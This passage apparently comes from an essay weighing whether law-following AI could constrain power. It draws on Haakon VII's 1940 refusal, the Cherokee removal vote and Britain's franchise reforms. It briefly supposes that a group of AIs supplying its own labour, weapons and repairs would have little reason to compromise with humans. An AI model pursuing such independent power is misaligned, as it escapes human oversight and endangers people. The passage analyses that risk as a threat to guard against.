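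Nobody has ever been able to build reliable obedience to the law into a ruler or an army, so history offers little evidence about whether law-following AI would work. The closest cases are people who gave something up to uphold a constitution. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940 and demanded that King Haakon recognise a puppet government, he told his ministers that he would give up the throne if they advised him to agree. Ginsburg and Melton credit his refusal with saving the constitution. One committed officeholder can therefore matter a great deal, but Haakon spent most of the next five years in exile, and Norway's constitution bound its rulers again only after Germany had lost the war.

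Every ruler in these cases also needed other humans. Even the colonists in Tasmania depended on convicts, soldiers and a government in London that could recall the governor. Some powerful people objected to the worst abuses, and the law to remove the Cherokee and other tribes passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. A group of AIs that could supply its own labour, weapons and repairs would have less reason to compromise than any past government had, unless it feared other AIs or cared about people.

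The most hopeful historical examples are cases where people had time to adapt. Britain took 96 years to move from the first Reform Act to equal votes for men and women, and held 24 general elections in that time. Each election gave voters a chance to respond to the changes industrialization had brought since the previous one. If AI caused as much change in a decade, voters who elected a parliament every five years would have two such chances.
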